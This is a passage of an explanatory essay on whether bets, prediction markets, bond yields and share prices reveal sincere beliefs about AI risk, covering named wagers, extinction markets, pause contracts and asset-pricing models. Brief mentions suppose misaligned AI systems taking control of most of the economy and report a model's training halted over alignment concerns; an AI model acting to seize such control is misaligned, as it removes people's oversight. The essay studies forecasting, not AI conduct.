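| Only the money matters | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| A dollar is worth twice as much to Remmelt after a crash | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Publicity is worth $1,000 to each | 13.3% | 20% |
| The same publicity, with stakes of $50 and $250 | any belief | any belief |

A reader asked why they didn't bet $50 against $250. One reason, shown in the bottom row, is that the publicity would outweigh the largest possible loss at those stakes. Another reader pointed out that a stake should be judged against the bettor's means, since the same sum is a smaller sacrifice for someone rich. Remmelt replied that he doesn't have a high income, which makes his $5,000 somewhat better evidence of sincere belief.

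The bet defined a crash as at least two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI in 2025 or 2026, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic in either year, and data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia in any quarter. But Remmelt expected a crash by 2029 rather than 2026, and he thought the most likely kind was a collapse in investment while subscription revenue mostly held up, so he could lose the bet even if he was right about the industry.

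Neither man had announced a settlement by early November 2026, and the deadline is the end of December. Marcus is almost certain to win, because Remmelt needs a full year's revenue at OpenAI or Anthropic to fall below the threshold, and both companies took in several times that amount in 2025. Remmelt's loss will be very weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because a company can make a lot of money from a dangerous product.

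### Bets on economic upheaval

The largest of these bets began in August 2026, when the economist Benjamin Moll proposed on X to bet against explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each, and Andrew Ho staked $100,000 against each of them. In total, $60,000 was staked on explosive growth and $240,000 against it, which implies a break-even probability of 20% for explosive growth.

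MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak. That peak must be at least a year old, and measuring from it excludes rebounds from recessions. For comparison, total US output grew by 18.9% in 1942, during mobilisation for war. Only humans count towards the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The bet is still open, and MacAskill's side could win as soon as the government publishes a qualifying figure. Otherwise, Moll's side wins in early 2034. Nobody has put money in escrow, so the bettors rely on one another's reputations.

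The economist Alex Tabarrok, known for calling a bet "a tax on bullshit", says in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that neither side is bluffing and that Moll is more likely to be right. The stakes make it plausible that neither is bluffing. If Ho secretly thought explosive growth was 40% likely, he would expect to lose $50,000 (0.4 × $200,000 − 0.6 × $50,000), which is a lot to pay for attention.

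The bettors' exact beliefs are harder to infer because a dollar might have a different value to them in a boom. If a dollar is then worth *k* times as much to a bettor as it would be otherwise, the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 4*k*). If a boom makes everyone so much richer that *k* is a half, the break-even probability is 33%. Taking MacAskill's side then implies a stronger belief in explosive growth than the odds suggest, and taking Moll's side implies less scepticism. For MacAskill himself, *k* may be above 1. If he wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks, and MacAskill might think such charities would need money more urgently in a boom. If *k* is 2, the break-even probability is 11%.

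A pessimist could reasonably take either side of this bet. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone before it has much effect on the economy should side with Moll, since a world where people survive to settle the bet is then probably one without a boom. Yudkowsky seems to hold such a view. In the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), a post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky listed a doubling of the world economy within four years "before the world ends" among the things he thought less likely than Christiano did. Christiano was willing to bet on several years of fast growth before 2045, but noted that it would be very hard for Yudkowsky to win before then unless the world ended.

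Bryan Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out a bet on economic boom or disaster with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the donor Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation. The break-even probability is again 16.7%, and the bet is still open. Output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

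The bet was meant to capture the idea that things will "get extremely crazy", and it does that well. But someone who expected only a boom could accept Karnofsky's side, as could someone who expected only a collapse, so his acceptance doesn't show how much he fears AI. Caplan has agreed to count goods that misaligned AI systems make for their own purposes, so an outcome in which humans lose control of most of the economy could count as a "feast".

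The money is a weak test of belief in the famine. If either man dies before the bet is resolved, the stakes are void, although a backup judge will still name a winner. In a disaster that killed half of humanity at random, the chance that both men survived would be 25%. Caplan is also the judge, so Karnofsky's willingness to bet depends partly on his trust in Caplan.

### A disaster that left the bettors alive

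In 2017, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet against a prediction that the British astronomer Martin Rees had made on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. Rees had predicted that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. According to Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, the stake was $400, with the winnings going to charity.

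Rees could have made the bet without thinking a disaster more likely than not, even though the break-even probability at even stakes is 50%. If he had put the chance at 10%, he would have expected to lose $320, but the money would have gone to charity and the bet would have drawn attention to a danger he had been writing about since 2002. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, calls the site "dysfunctional and poorly-structured" as a prediction market.

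The bet is more useful as a test of whether a wager on mass death can pay out. COVID-19 killed far more than a million people, but the bet avoided the problems with paying out on extinction because both men were alive when it came due, they could discuss it by email, and $400 was still worth having.

Rees and Pinker couldn't agree on a winner because the bet excluded natural pandemics and they couldn't be sure what had caused this one. In January 2021 most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to humans, which would have made Pinker the winner. But neither man thought they could dismiss the possibility of a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan, so they decided to wait.

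The science writer Matt Ridley, who thinks that the virus did leak, described in The Spectator in December 2024 how Rees and Pinker had decided to settle their bet. They agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had called a laboratory leak more likely than not. Ridley checked the list and found that none of the agencies was likely to do so, whatever had happened in Wuhan. Most had taken no position, one was Chinese, and one no longer existed. Rees and Pinker used a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which resolved "No", so Pinker won.

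By then Pinker put the probability of a laboratory leak at 60%, but he could still expect to win. If there was a 5% chance that two agencies would say a leak had happened when it had, Rees had only a 3% chance of winning. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) admitted that the original bet had been "too-vague-to-settle" and agreed that winning it did not resolve the scientific question. The precise rule made the bet possible to settle, but also made it a bet about how public health agencies behave rather than about biology.

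The evidence kept changing after the deadline. Within weeks the CIA favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence (Fortune, 2025), but it wasn't on the list. In *COVID's origins*, members of a World Health Organization advisory group say that most of the peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal origin, and that certainty is impossible without more data.

A similar bet on AI could set the threshold at a million deaths, and the winner could still expect to collect. But the bettors would have to decide in advance what counts as an AI disaster. If a terrorist released a virus after getting advice from a chatbot, a sceptic could blame the terrorist and a pessimist could blame the chatbot. The bettors would also need a judge with no stake in the answer. Rees told Ridley that he hoped nobody would ever find out what happened in Wuhan, because finding a villain would make relations between the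 US and China worse. Scott Alexander, who also has a bet on the origin of COVID-19, has kept its terms secret to avoid biasing the resolution, according to *Open Thread 446* (2026).

### The Mathematical Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued for years about how suddenly AI would become powerful, and they looked for a question that would test their views early. They settled on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

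Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. Christiano proposed that the winner receive credit based on how much more likely he had rated the result than the loser had. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, because he had given that outcome a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%. If none did, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

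In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that their models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that the question had resolved in Yudkowsky's favour. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result was poor evidence of new abilities, because the five problems were no harder than ones that AI had already solved and the sixth was much harder.

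Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes powerful very suddenly, from 30% to 50%. Both matter for risk, but he did not say how his probability of catastrophe would change. He also warned that the question mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky had found no cleaner disagreement that would "resolve before the end of days".

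The credit for winning such a bet also changes an onlooker's view of the risk less than one might expect. If an onlooker gives equal weight to two forecasters, who put the risk of extinction at 80% and 20%, the average is 50%. If the first forecaster wins the bet and the onlooker doubles that forecaster's weight, the average rises to 60%. One commenter thought doubling was far too much for a question to which neither bettor had given much thought, and suggested a factor of about 1.05, which would raise the average from 50% to 50.7%. Christiano largely agreed that doubling was unreasonable as advice to onlookers.

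Caplan's disagreement with Matthew Barnett also outlasts a bet. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan expects to lose an earlier AI bet to Barnett but wants to make another on the same theme. Barnett had already bet Ted Sanders that world output or energy use would rise 30% above its previous yearly peak by 2043, and Caplan wanted to join the bet on Sanders's side.

### Why people refuse

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would stay "normal" for three years. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer wanted to test whether people who predict upheaval from AI believe what they say. He chose economic statistics because they are "more-or-less objective and measurable", in a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*. DeBoer would win if unemployment was no higher than 18% in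 February 2029, at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 were in the labour force, and several other conditions held. By deBoer's account, Alexander didn't accept and suggested a ten-year term instead.

Alexander could refuse the bet and still think upheaval was a serious possibility. If the stakes were equal, he should have accepted only if he thought it more likely than not that at least one condition would fail within three years. Traders on the Manifold forecasting market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning. Someone who agreed with them would see a 39% chance of extraordinary economic disruption by 2029 and should still refuse. The counter-offer suggests that Alexander was more confident of upheaval within ten years than within three.

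People also refuse bets that are favourable on their own estimates. Someone with savings of $25,000 who puts the chance of explosive growth at 30% could stake $10,000 against $40,000 on the terms that MacAskill accepted. By their own estimate, they would gain $5,000 on average but have a 70% chance of losing two-fifths of their savings. If they value each doubling of their wealth equally, they should refuse unless they put the chance above about 35%. A larger stake therefore makes accepting a bet stronger evidence of belief, but refusing it weaker evidence.

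A small stake carries little risk but also offers little gain. At $100 against $400, the same person would expect to make $50 after seven years, and would have to negotiate the terms and trust a stranger to pay. They may already have a much larger bet on the same outcome if they own shares that would rise sharply in a boom. An opponent's eagerness can also be a reason for caution. Marcus described himself as an experienced trader looking to profit, and a sensible person might wonder what he knew.

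The challenger usually gains publicity, whether or not anyone accepts. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes DeBoer writing that he was hoping to "get a little juice" by challenging Alexander. A well-known person who accepts gives the challenger an audience and risks losing in public, and the money does little to make up for that.

Those who accept are a poor guide to pessimists in general, since the people who took up Moll's public proposal were presumably among the most confident of those who saw it. A refusal is stronger evidence of insincerity if someone claims a very high probability and turns down modest bets on generous terms from several trustworthy people. A person who says explosive growth is 90% likely would expect to gain $3,500 by staking $1,000 on MacAskill's terms. If they kept refusing and gave no reason, an observer could fairly doubt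 that they believed their own estimate.

### Bets on protective policies

Pessimists can't collect winnings if humanity goes extinct, so a proposal that circulated online in 2026 was for them to bet that governments would adopt policies that make survival more likely. Examples included a US moratorium on new data centres and an agreement between the US and China on advanced AI. A pessimist would win money if such a policy were adopted, when they would be more likely to live to spend it, and would otherwise lose money that they might not have lived to spend.

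Imagine a contract that pays $1 if a moratorium passes. A pessimist thinks that it has a 10% chance of passing, and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with it and a 45% chance without it. If they would otherwise save the money, they should compare only the worlds in which they survive. The contract is worth

0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.45) = 0.18

or about 18 cents. A sceptic who also gives the moratorium a 10% chance, but sees no danger either way, would pay only 10 cents. The pessimist can therefore trade profitably with anyone who shares their view of politics, and doesn't need to find someone who is enthusiastic about AI.

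An observer who sees someone pay 18 cents can't tell whether the buyer fears extinction or just thinks the moratorium has an 18% chance. If many pessimists traded this way, the price would also become a worse forecast of the policy.

It is unclear whether pessimists should even bet in favour of the policy. One commenter argued that a donor who wants to reduce the risk would find money most useful if decent policies passed or narrowly failed, and less useful if policy was so good that the danger had gone or so bad that nothing could help. Such a donor might sensibly bet against a moratorium, to have more money for reducing the risk if it failed. Another commenter pointed out that a pessimist who bets $100 on a moratorium will owe the other bettor $100 if it doesn't pass, which gives that person a reason to work against it.

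## Prediction markets and asset prices

Colbourn and deBoer both wanted an audience for their bets, but people can trade on prediction markets without making their names public. The two largest are Polymarket and Kalshi. Polymarket traders use cryptocurrency wallets that don't have to carry a name, while Kalshi checks its traders' identities but doesn't publish them. Manifold, where people trade with play money, and Metaculus, where forecasters earn points, both allow pseudonyms. A safety researcher could therefore act on a private risk estimate of 2%, or a sceptic on one of 20%, without colleagues finding out.

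### Extinction markets that work like polls

Manifold's users have created many markets on whether and how AI will wipe out humanity. Nobody who buys "yes" can collect if it happens, and anyone who buys "no" ties up play money, called mana, for decades. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists about a dozen such markets, and a commenter there pointed out that many of them "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls".

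In April 2026, Manifold's market *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had eight traders and put OpenAI at 24%. By May, one more person had joined, another 50 mana had been traded, and OpenAI was at 48%. New users receive 1,000 mana free, so a twentieth of one person's allowance was enough to double the probability.

The market's first rule assigns primary responsibility to a single developer, so the thirteen prices should add up to about 100%. In May they added up to 365%. The "organization(s)" in the title leaves some room for more than one winner, but hardly for three or four. On an ordinary market, traders would sell the overpriced options until the total came down. Nobody does so here, because they could collect a profit only if AI had wiped out humanity.

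Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* gets around this by paying out if humanity survives. Its creator promises to poll experts in 2100 on what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. Seventeen traders put the answer at 38%. But they are forecasting the opinions of experts who will know that humanity survived and may therefore think the danger was smaller. A trader who puts the risk at 50% could sensibly bet on a much lower number.

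Metaculus has more participants and no betting. The forecast on its main extinction question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), stood at 1% in November 2025, with about 1,700 forecasters. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 35% chance that the world's population will fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period by 2100. On another question, 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance that, if the population falls below 400 million, humans will go extinct within 20 years.

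Metaculus forecasts have also depended on how the question was worded. The extinction question once stood at 0.3%, while a series of questions about global catastrophes implied a 12% chance that more than 95% of humanity would die. These forecasts were consistent only if about one in forty such collapses would end in extinction. When 44 forecasters were later asked directly for that chance, they put it at more than one in five. Different people answered the questions at different times, so each forecaster may have been consistent. Even so, a reader could have quoted the site's view of extinction risk as 0.3% or, by combining the other forecasts, as about 3%.

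Points don't solve the payout problem either, because only survivors can earn them. One forecaster suggested, half in jest, that the best strategy on the extinction question is to enter the lowest possible probability. On Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, a commenter speaking for Metaculus said that where extinction biases the incentives, "we encourage forecasters to predict their true beliefs". Similar appeals to honesty worked in one experiment on partisans and failed in another.

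However, forecasters might give such a low number even if they were answering honestly. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from any cause was also 1%, and nobody scored them on it. People who enjoy forecasting seem to give low estimates of extinction whether or not they have an incentive to understate the risk.

### Real money on pauses and laws

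People bet real money on what companies and governments will do about AI, since those contracts can pay out. Of these, Kalshi's contract on a safety pause is the most closely related to AI risk. According to Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, it pays $1 if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses training or development of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons before the deadline. In early June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* showed a price of 10 cents and $4 in trades over the previous 24 hours.

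The table adds prices from ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* and Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*. It also adds prices from two pages on Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket, titled *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* and *The market moved*.

| Contract | Date in 2026 | Price | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company pauses research for safety before 2027 (Kalshi) | Early June | 10% | $4 in a day |
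| AI regulation becomes law by the end of 2026 (Kalshi) | Early June | 17% | $31 in a day |
| US enacts an AI safety bill before 2027 (Polymarket) | April 25 | 27% | None in a day |
| The same contract | Mid-May | 30% | $98,190 in total |
| US removes public access to another major AI model in 2026 (Polymarket) | July | 44% | $5,500 in total |

In July, Orrery also showed a 17% price for a federal ban on an open source AI model, with no recent trades. On October 10, Polymarket posted that traders saw a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors that the figure was "far too high" to ignore because traders had real money at risk, but didn't give the amount. On the same day, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*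 (2026) made the same point about the 6% figure, which was much more reassuring.

None of these prices is an estimate of how dangerous AI is. A pessimist who thinks the companies are reckless and a sceptic who sees no reason for a pause should both give a pause a low chance. An AI safety law could pass because legislators are frightened of AI or because they want to look tough on technology companies. In a January 2026 *Mantic Monday* post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that the big exchanges don't cover important questions such as "Will AI be misaligned?", partly because such questions are hard to resolve.

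The exchanges could attract money to a question about mass death. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* describes a market that drew nearly $1 million in trading within a few hours in March, before Polymarket removed it.

### Thin trading

Prices are more trustworthy when many informed people are ready to trade against a mistake. Asterisk (2026) published an analysis of several thousand Kalshi and Polymarket contracts by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus. Among contracts that lasted 90 days or more, the ones with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter ones, trading volume made no significant difference. (The analyst now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, which compete with prediction markets.)

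The contracts on AI pauses and laws run for many months, so they are among those for which trading volume seems to matter. The median contract on wars, epidemics and similar risks had $82,000 of trading. Kalshi's pause contract had much less. ClearMarket put its total at $5,000, while Longterm Wiki had given about $27,000 in February, so the two sites presumably count differently. Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19 averaged $8,000. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them implied a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a certain level, which they did.

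Most of the $25 million that *Asterisk* counts in AI markets is bet on which company will have the top-ranked model on a given date. The analyst thinks these markets are too flawed to help anyone make a decision, because they cover very short periods and rely on a ranking that experts don't respect.

A thin market is also cheap to manipulate. When Polymarket's contract on an AI safety bill stood at 27 cents in April, visible offers to buy and sell totaled $12,500, and the price had risen 10 cents in a week. A campaigner who wanted journalists to report that "markets expect" an AI law could have moved the price for less than Colbourn promised to repay Grilo. Pseudonymity makes this easier because nobody can tell a campaigner from an investor. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back, but when only a few dollars are traded a day, they may not notice for weeks.

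### Insiders and disputed outcomes

The people who know most about a coming pause work at the AI companies. Kalshi's rules for its contract on a pause, as reproduced in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, bar trading by staff of the organisations whose announcements can settle the contract and by anyone with confidential information about it. Alexander argues that insider trading hurts other traders but helps people who consult the market, because it makes prices more accurate. On that view, the ban makes the contract fairer but less informative. Because of the ban, the price also can't show what AI company employees privately believe, although their sincerity is what people most often question.

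One good reason for the ban is that some insiders can cause the event they bet on. Alexander describes how Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended an investor call by reading out words that people had bet on. In another case, somebody changed a respected institute's map of the war in Ukraine to show a Russian advance that hadn't happened, just before a contract that relied on the map was due to settle. The institute called the change unapproved and dismissed a member of staff. An AI company executive could similarly bet on a safety pause and then describe a routine delay as one.

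Kalshi limits the temptation by setting an accountability level of $25,000 per trader, the size at which an exchange can ask traders to explain their positions. That is far less than a real pause would cost a company, but it could be enough to influence the wording of a press release. Kalshi and Polymarket tightened their rules and added surveillance tools in March 2026, after two senators announced a bill that threatened their business, according to Sweet's *Kalshi and Polymarket rush to update their policies* (2026). In November, Kalshi suspended its contracts on which words President Trump would say because the CFTC ordered it to, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* (2026).

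Prediction markets also need someone to decide what happened. At Kalshi, an employee decides. At Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and the losing voters forfeit part of their holdings to the winners. Voters gain by matching one another, as in reciprocal scoring, and the system usually works. But in March 2025, a group of traders pushed through a vote that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the US when it hadn't. They chose a time when Polymarket's employees were away, and Polymarket endorsed "yes" once the vote was clearly heading that way.

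Most disputes come from vague terms rather than cheating. Polymarket decided that the American raid to capture Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 was not an "invasion" of Venezuela, because the contract required an attempt to control territory. "Pause" is at least as vague. Longterm Wiki notes that companies often delay models for safety without announcing a pause, and that the Kalshi contract is in effect a bet on whether *The New York Times* will publish a certain kind of article.

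*OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted training of an advanced model in August 2026 over security and alignment concerns. Read literally, Kalshi's terms cover a pause on any one model, so this looks like a "yes". The June price of 10 cents doesn't show that traders thought a pause unlikely, because they would have paid the same if they saw a 50% chance of some safety pause this year and a 20% chance that Kalshi would count it.

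### Why the fear of extinction should raise interest rates

Government bonds trade in far larger amounts than any of these contracts, and hardly anyone buys them to make a point about AI. But like a contract on survival, they pay only if somebody is alive to collect. Investors who fear extinction should therefore pay less for long-term bonds, which should raise the bonds' yields.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop this idea into a method for inferring investors' expectations of AI from interest rates. They point out that expecting an AI boom would raise rates, just as expecting doom would. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings.

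The standard formula for this is the Ramsey rule. With the risk of death added, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *θg*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *m* is the yearly probability of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1, and people expect 1% yearly growth and no extinction. The real rate is then 2%. If they come to expect 30% yearly growth, which is how Chow and colleagues define a successful AI transformation, the rate rises to 31%. If they instead still expect 1% growth but also a 20% chance of extinction over ten years, *m* is about 2.2% and the rate rises to 4.2%.

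Chow and colleagues checked the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, some going back to 1985. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. They found a similar link across 89 countries when they estimated real rates by subtracting professional forecasters' inflation expectations from the yields on ordinary bonds. Nobody can run such a check for extinction, so for that half of the argument they rely on theory and earlier research into how the risk of death affects saving.

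In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) took the first view. It cited a 30-year real rate of 1.6% and a one-year rate of 1.2%, and called the one-year rate "utterly at odds" with human-level AI arriving within 20 years. But in the theory of Chow and colleagues, a one-year rate reflects only what people expect over the next year.

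The 30-year rate is better evidence, but it is not very sensitive to beliefs about extinction. If all investors thought there was a 20% chance of extinction within 30 years, they would pay about 20% less for a 30-year bond, which would raise its annual yield by only about 0.75 percentage points.

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Increase in the 30-year yield |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 points |
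| 20% | 0.75 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 5.5 points |

Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a whole aren't close to certain of either doom or extreme abundance. But they can't show whether investors put the risk of doom at 5% or 20%, because economists don't know the other terms in the formula to within half a percentage point.

### Replies to the interest rate argument

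Interest rates reflect the beliefs of people with money to lend, and few of them may have a view on AI. In an efficient market, the few who do should be able to profit until the price is right. Readers of *AGI and the EMH*, a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments about whether those few can. One suggested that if traders don't analyse transformative AI, this may show that there is no profit in doing so.

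A pessimist could borrow to spend before the end, or bet against long-term bonds. Borrowing runs into the limits on credit that Colbourn met, and a few thousand people doing it wouldn't move the market for government debt. Betting against bonds looks more promising. If the real yield on a 30-year bond that pays everything at maturity rises from 1.6% to 2.6%, its price falls by about a quarter, and anyone who bet against it gains. But the gain comes only if other investors become worried or excited about AI while there is still time to spend it. A pessimist who expects most people to dismiss the danger until it is too late has no financial reason to make the bet.

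Many other forces also move interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve officials about the natural rate, which is roughly the real rate when the economy is neither overheating nor in a slump. As a Fed governor, Stephen Miran argued that tariffs and other recent policies were pushing the natural rate down strongly. Uncertainty can lower rates too, because people save more when they can't tell whether they will be rich or poor. An investor who thought AI might either enrich everyone or take their job could therefore save more.

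Economists also disagree about the theory. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mainly creates things that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to life, people might want to save more for them, and rates could fall.

The economist Caleb Maresca has obtained opposite results for interest rates from two models. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that the households with the most wealth when AI arrives will control most of the automated labour. Competition for wealth then raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%. The second model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for more differences between households. In this model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the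 rate on safe loans falls to near zero. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth hadn't shown up in interest rates.

### What bond yields do when a new model comes out

Changes in bond yields around AI news are easier to interpret than the level of yields, because most other influences on yields aren't timed to AI companies' announcements. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the simple theory, yields should rise if new models make investors expect a boom or a disaster.

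Bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. To see whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured the changes around those dates. The result was significant for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, after correcting for the number of bonds tested (*p* = 0.039), but not for 30 days on either side (*p* = 0.13).

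They also sorted the releases by how Metaculus forecasts changed. The median forecast date for general AI moved closer on 17 of the release dates and further away on 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 dates when it moved closer. So investors seem to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues' argument predicts.

In the simplest model, this means each release made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. The second reading is hard to believe. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculates from an earlier version of the study that, on that reading, the releases of 2023 and 2024 together cut the yearly probability investors gave to an extreme outcome by 3 percentage points. Investors must then have put that probability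 at 3% a year or more beforehand, which amounts to at least a 60% chance over 30 years. Almost nobody thinks investors considered an extreme outcome that likely in 2022.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including that AI may shift income towards rich people who save a lot, which would raise demand for safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, from The Two Cents, presents another explanation by Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author. If AI makes the economy grow, the US government will collect more tax and find its debts easier to repay, so its bonds become safer and investors accept a lower yield.

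Björkegren added models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points after closed models and rose by about the same amount after open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. A rise in the fear of extinction after open releases would fit this pattern, since some people in AI safety consider open models especially dangerous. So would an expectation that open models will spread the gains more widely, or that firms will borrow to build their own systems. Björkegren cautions that there is little data and that release dates might coincide with other news.

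These studies are good evidence that something about AI affects the price of government debt. They provide almost no evidence about whether investors fear extinction, because expecting a boom and expecting a disaster move yields in the same direction, and economists don't yet agree on whether that direction is up or down.

### Betting against the stock market

People who doubt pessimists' sincerity often ask why they don't bet against the stock market, usually by *short selling*, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. A short seller doesn't have to find an opponent or make the bet public, so refusing to short might look like stronger evidence of insincerity than refusing to bet with deBoer.

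A short seller benefits only if the share price falls while there is still time to spend the money. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 20%, and thinks that share prices would collapse well beforehand in only a quarter of those cases. The pessimist sells $10,000 of shares short. In the 5% of cases where prices collapse in time, the pessimist gains $10,000 if the shares become worthless. In the 80% where humanity survives, the pessimist loses $10,000 if share prices double over the decade. In the other 15%, everyone dies before the bet pays. On these assumptions, the expected loss is $7,500. Options would cap the loss, but they expire, so the pessimist would have to keep buying new ones while waiting.

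Someone who expects AI to become very powerful before it causes a catastrophe has a reason to own shares in companies that make chips and models, because those companies could earn enormous profits in the meantime. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped, and therefore harmless, has a better reason to sell the same shares short. Treating short selling as a sign of sincere worry about AI risk can therefore mistake the second person for the first.

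The level of the stock market is poor evidence of what investors believe about AI risk. Chow and colleagues argue that AI's effect on share prices is ambiguous even in theory, because fear of extinction lowers prices while hope of growth may raise them. A common formula values a share at its next dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate of dividends. With a $4 dividend, a 6% return and 2% growth, the share is worth $100. Adding a 2.2% yearly risk of extinction lowers its value to about $65. If the same investors also expect dividends to grow by 4.2% a year for as long as humanity survives, the share is worth $100 again. An observer who sees a price of $100 therefore can't tell whether investors have never thought about AI or expect it to bring both faster growth and a risk of extinction.

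Chow and colleagues point out that even growth alone could lower share prices if it raises interest rates enough to outweigh the larger profits. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* also concedes that share prices are hard to interpret, and looks instead for unusual gaps between companies that AI should help and those it should hurt. In 2023 prices looked "pretty normal". That was fair evidence that investors didn't expect an imminent transformation, but it didn't show whether pessimists were sincere, because they own a tiny part of the stock market.

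Insurance prices could in principle measure beliefs about AI risk more directly. Investors in a *catastrophe bond* receive high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the extra interest reflects the risk they see. Such bonds are common for hurricanes and earthquakes, but none for AI appears to have a public price yet.

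## Choosing proxy questions and testing them

Bond yields and share prices move for so many reasons that they are weak evidence of anyone's fear of extinction. Researchers and bettors have more control when they choose the event themselves. A useful proxy question needs an answer that arrives soon and that both pessimists and sceptics will accept. The two groups also have to expect different answers, or they will have nothing to bet on. The hardest condition to meet is that the answer has to change somebody's estimate of the long-run risk.

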